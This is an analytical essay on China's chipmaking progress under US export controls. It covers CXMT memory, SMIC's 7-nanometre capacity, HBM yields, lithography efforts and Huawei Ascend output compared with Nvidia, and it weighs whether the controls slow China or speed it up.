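The US bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking tools had not passed by early December. Zhang (2026) reported in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that its sponsors wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that a spokeswoman for one of them expected them to succeed. The Dutch foreign minister was trying to stop it. If it passes, the Dutch trade minister plans to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Bakolia in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. ASML would also face penalties in China, which adopted decrees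 this year against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

### Progress by stage

The table lists the stages from the one China has found easiest to replace to the hardest. The order is a judgment because no single measure covers every stage.

| Stage | Main Chinese companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Large and experienced, with access to most foreign tools |
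| Ordinary DRAM | CXMT | About 9% of world revenue |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier | Gaining share, mostly on less demanding steps |
| Design software | Empyrean | Complete for some kinds of chip, but not for advanced processors |
| Processor dies | SMIC | Mass production at 7 nanometres, on foreign machines |
| HBM | CXMT, XMC | Low yields and little output |
| Immersion DUV machines | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | No confirmed use in volume production |
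| EUV machines | A state-led project | A prototype that has made no working chips |

China does best where it had an established industry or could keep buying foreign equipment. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly and packaging work there for decades. Epoch AI notes that export controls do not cover most of the tools for hybrid (solder-free) bonding. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these tools, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

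### Ordinary memory

CXMT had 9 percent of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3*. Counterpoint first put CXMT's second-quarter share at 7 percent and later at 10, so the apparent changes between quarters are unreliable. CXMT runs three fabs that can each make about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned fabs could take its total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Samsung makes 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month.

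CXMT prints its newest DRAM without EUV by splitting the finest patterns into four steps. This costs more, but record DRAM prices cover the extra cost. The company made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. High prices from the worldwide memory shortage are therefore helping to fund China's expansion.

### Tools and design software

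Naura makes deposition, etching and cleaning tools, and AMEC specialises in etching. SiCarrier, a state-backed company with close ties to Huawei, showed tools for many of the main steps at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025.

Export controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers by giving their customers more reason to try domestic tools. SMIC still risks losing yield when it tries a new tool, but it has to weigh that against the chance that its American or Japanese supplier will have to stop deliveries. It can also try a Chinese etching tool on one undemanding layer and use foreign tools for the rest, so the supplier can learn with little risk to the whole wafer.

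Design software has been harder to replace. Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, covers the full design of analogue chips and display panels but not of advanced processors. Its 2024 revenue was about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million), or 7 percent of Synopsys's revenue in one quarter of 2026. Huawei announced in 2023 that it and its partners had replaced foreign tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. For anything finer, Chinese designers still rely heavily on foreign software, much of it already installed. An old copy probably stays useful longer in China than in Taiwan because SMIC's processes change more slowly than TSMC's.

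### SMIC without EUV

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. The controls have created a chokepoint inside China by cutting designers off from TSMC. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices, but its gross margin was only 25.3 percent, compared with TSMC's 66.4 percent in the third quarter.

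SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The version of TSMC's N3 that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone processor made on N+3, which found that density had improved but a large gap in energy efficiency remained. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be 20 percent denser and TSMC to keep a twofold lead through 2030.

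Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its advanced output at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal, cited by 莊, reported about 30,000 a month for all Chinese chipmakers in 2025 and plans for more than 500,000 by 2030. The plan is hard to judge because the companies may define "advanced" differently, but it would require output to grow roughly tenfold or more in five years from either starting point.

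### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT's success with ordinary DRAM has not carried over to HBM. In late October it was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, a generation behind HBM4. People quoted in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* said only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same number of working parts. One of the people also said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3 in tests.

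Low yields leave room for quick gains. Raising its yield from 20 to 30 percent would give CXMT 50 percent more memory from the same wafers, an increase SK hynix could not reach from 70 percent even with perfect yields. CXMT also has an unusual reason to sell a poor product early, because Chinese buyers on the grey market pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM.

### Lithography machines

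China has not yet shown that it can replace even the DUV machines it imports. SMEE, its best-known lithography company, has an immersion machine, but nobody has confirmed that it is in production. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing another immersion machine, made by Yuliangsheng, a company linked to SiCarrier.

The imported machines could support a much larger output of advanced chips than China has now. Suppose a machine exposes 250 wafers an hour for 70 percent of the time, and each advanced wafer needs 60 immersion exposures. One machine could then support about 25,600 advanced wafers a year, and 300 machines about 7.7 million. That is roughly ten times SMIC's advanced output, based on SemiAnalysis's figures, though most of the machines are busy with memory and older chips. A ban on new machines would therefore take years to reduce accelerator output.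 A ban on servicing could reduce it much sooner, because worn parts and drifting alignment would lower yields.

The EUV project is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that filled most of a factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The mirrors are a particular difficulty, as Zeiss's long monopoly on them suggests.

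ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. China may be faster because it knows which approach works and can hire people who have done it. But making a working chip would not be enough, since a foundry needs machines that run all day at high yield. Analysts cited by 莊 expect China to need at least ten years to match present technology. US officials worried in June 2026 that one of ASML's EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied shipping one, and a single machine without ASML's engineers would be more useful for study than for production.

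### Accelerator output in 2026

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same figure for 2026. The last column below shows each product's computing power in H100s, counted using Epoch AI's method, with the 910C's figure taken as the remainder.

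| Accelerator | Units | Source of memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, freed partly by smuggled supplies | 340,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million accelerators, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is 3.8 percent of that, or 6 percent at most within Epoch AI's range. Fubon's higher forecast of 8.2 million Nvidia units would lower the share to about 2.8 percent with the same product mix.

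DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13 percent of the world total. If all of them matched the average Huawei product, together they would have about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. China looks much stronger when measured by units than by computing power because its accelerators are less powerful. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

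About a third of Huawei's AI accelerators, and 43 percent of their total computing power, depend on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months before the American ban on exporting it to China, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the remaining stacks in 2026. Huawei also got processor dies from TSMC through Sophgo. Without foreign memory, Huawei's 2026 output would equal the computing power of 500,000 H100s, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output. SMIC makes the processor dies for those accelerators in China and CXMT makes the memory there, but both use imported lithography machines.

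Even the Chinese HBM in the table is doubtful. Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator, so HBM3E that CXMT starts in December will not ship in an accelerator before May 2027. The 240,000 units are plausible only if CXMT or XMC was already making an older kind of HBM in volume. Without those units, Huawei's total falls to 1.26 million, and its computing power to 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

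### Is memory or SMIC the limit?

Epoch AI identifies HBM as the binding constraint on Huawei, and recent prices support this. Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported that by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Huawei card. At the new price, it offers about six times as much.

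*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has told investors that a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity will hold back Chinese accelerators through 2028.

A rough wafer count helps compare the two views. Epoch AI's example of a 70 percent yield on a 137 mm² phone processor implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to Huawei's main products, counts only defect-free dies, and assumes that SMIC makes every die.

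| Product | Units | Finished products per wafer | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 (two dies of 400 mm²) | 1.07 million | 25 | 43,000 |
| Ascend 910C (two dies of 665 mm²) | 430,000 | 7 | 61,000 |
| Phone processors (137 mm²) | 50 million | 321 | 156,000 |
| Total | | | 260,000 |

The figure of 50 million phones is an assumption. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that SMIC can make about 630,000 advanced wafers in 2026, so Huawei would use 41 percent of them. If capacity were still 30,000 wafers a month, Huawei would use 72 percent, and all other Chinese designers would share the rest. In either case, Huawei could get more accelerator dies by making fewer phones, but it has no comparable way to get more HBM.

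The 950PR complicates this conclusion because it uses no HBM, yet in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Tom's Hardware expected the planned 750,000 units to fall short of demand. Something else must limit its supply, whether wafers, packaging or the price of ordinary DRAM. HBM therefore probably limits Huawei's best accelerators, while SMIC's capacity limits the cheaper ones and Huawei's smaller rivals. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei acknowledged in September that supply could not keep up with demand, even as it brought forward the training version of its next accelerator by three quarters.

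### Larger systems and stacked dies

Huawei tries to make up for weak accelerators by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. The comparison overstates Huawei's advantage, because any two accelerators in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, whereas distant ones in Huawei's system have to share connections. Linking more accelerators also doesn't increase the number Huawei can build.

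For the longer term, Huawei plans to bond one processor die on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors, whose smaller dies are more likely to work. If such a die yields 70 percent, two untested dies both work 49 percent of the time. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die yields 12 percent, and both dies in a pair work about 1 percent of the time. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid many bad pairs, but large dies also run much hotter. The first Ascend with stacked dies is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a stacked design on a far denser process.

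### Do controls hold China back or speed it up?

The argument that export controls work is based on production volume. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projected that even under very aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It assumed that Huawei made 800,000 units in 2025, which was twice the highest public estimate at the time and matches Epoch AI's current estimate. China expanded production faster than most analysts expected but still fell further behind because Nvidia's output grew faster.

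Epoch AI expects the gap to last. Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would reach 11 percent. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors would account for nearly as much of the gap as its shortage of memory.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that export controls that go too far could speed up China's development of rival machines. His finance chief made the same argument against the MATCH Act in October. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, but controls do give Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise have refused to test their products. Some critics of the bill also argue that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, engineers there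 would take them apart and copy them.

John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, answers that Beijing will use the imported machines to build its own industry and push ASML out anyway. Beijing's earlier plans give his argument some support. In 2015, four years before the Dutch blocked the EUV sale, it set a goal of making 70 percent of the chips China needs by 2025. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) cites observers who call substitution irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, relaxing the controls would give China more chips without slowing its toolmakers.

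Controls can reduce China's output now but also end its need for the imports sooner. Suppose a servicing ban starting in 2027 cut China's advanced wafer output by 30 percent until its own immersion machines were ready, and those machines then raised output to 50 percent above the present level. Suppose also that without the ban, the machines would have been ready in 2034.

| Arrival of Chinese machines with the ban | Output lost before they arrive | Output gained by 2034 |
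|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1.2 years' worth | 1.5 years' worth |
| 2033 | 1.8 years' worth | 0.5 years' worth |

With these invented numbers, the ban backfires only if it speeds up China's toolmakers by about three years. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most might still accept the ban in that case.

The evidence so far supports the controls on lithography and HBM more than those on simpler tools. After seven years without access to EUV machines, China has built a prototype but has not made chips with it, while Chinese companies have gained ground in etching and deposition. But etching and deposition tools were also easier to copy, so this difference does not show what effect the controls had. A better test would compare similar tools under different rules. Naura launched a hybrid bonder in March 2026 although Chinese companies could still buy Besi's. This suggests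 that Chinese companies look for substitutes even without a ban, though they may also have feared a future one.

Huawei's output in 2027 should be more informative, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone. If production falls or stalls, the growth of 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on parts bought before the controls took hold. If it rises well above 880,000 H100 equivalents with memory that teardowns trace to CXMT, the HBM controls will have delayed China for less time than Epoch AI expects. In lithography, evidence of progress would be a Chinese immersion machine printing the critical layers of SMIC's 7-nanometre wafers at normal yields.
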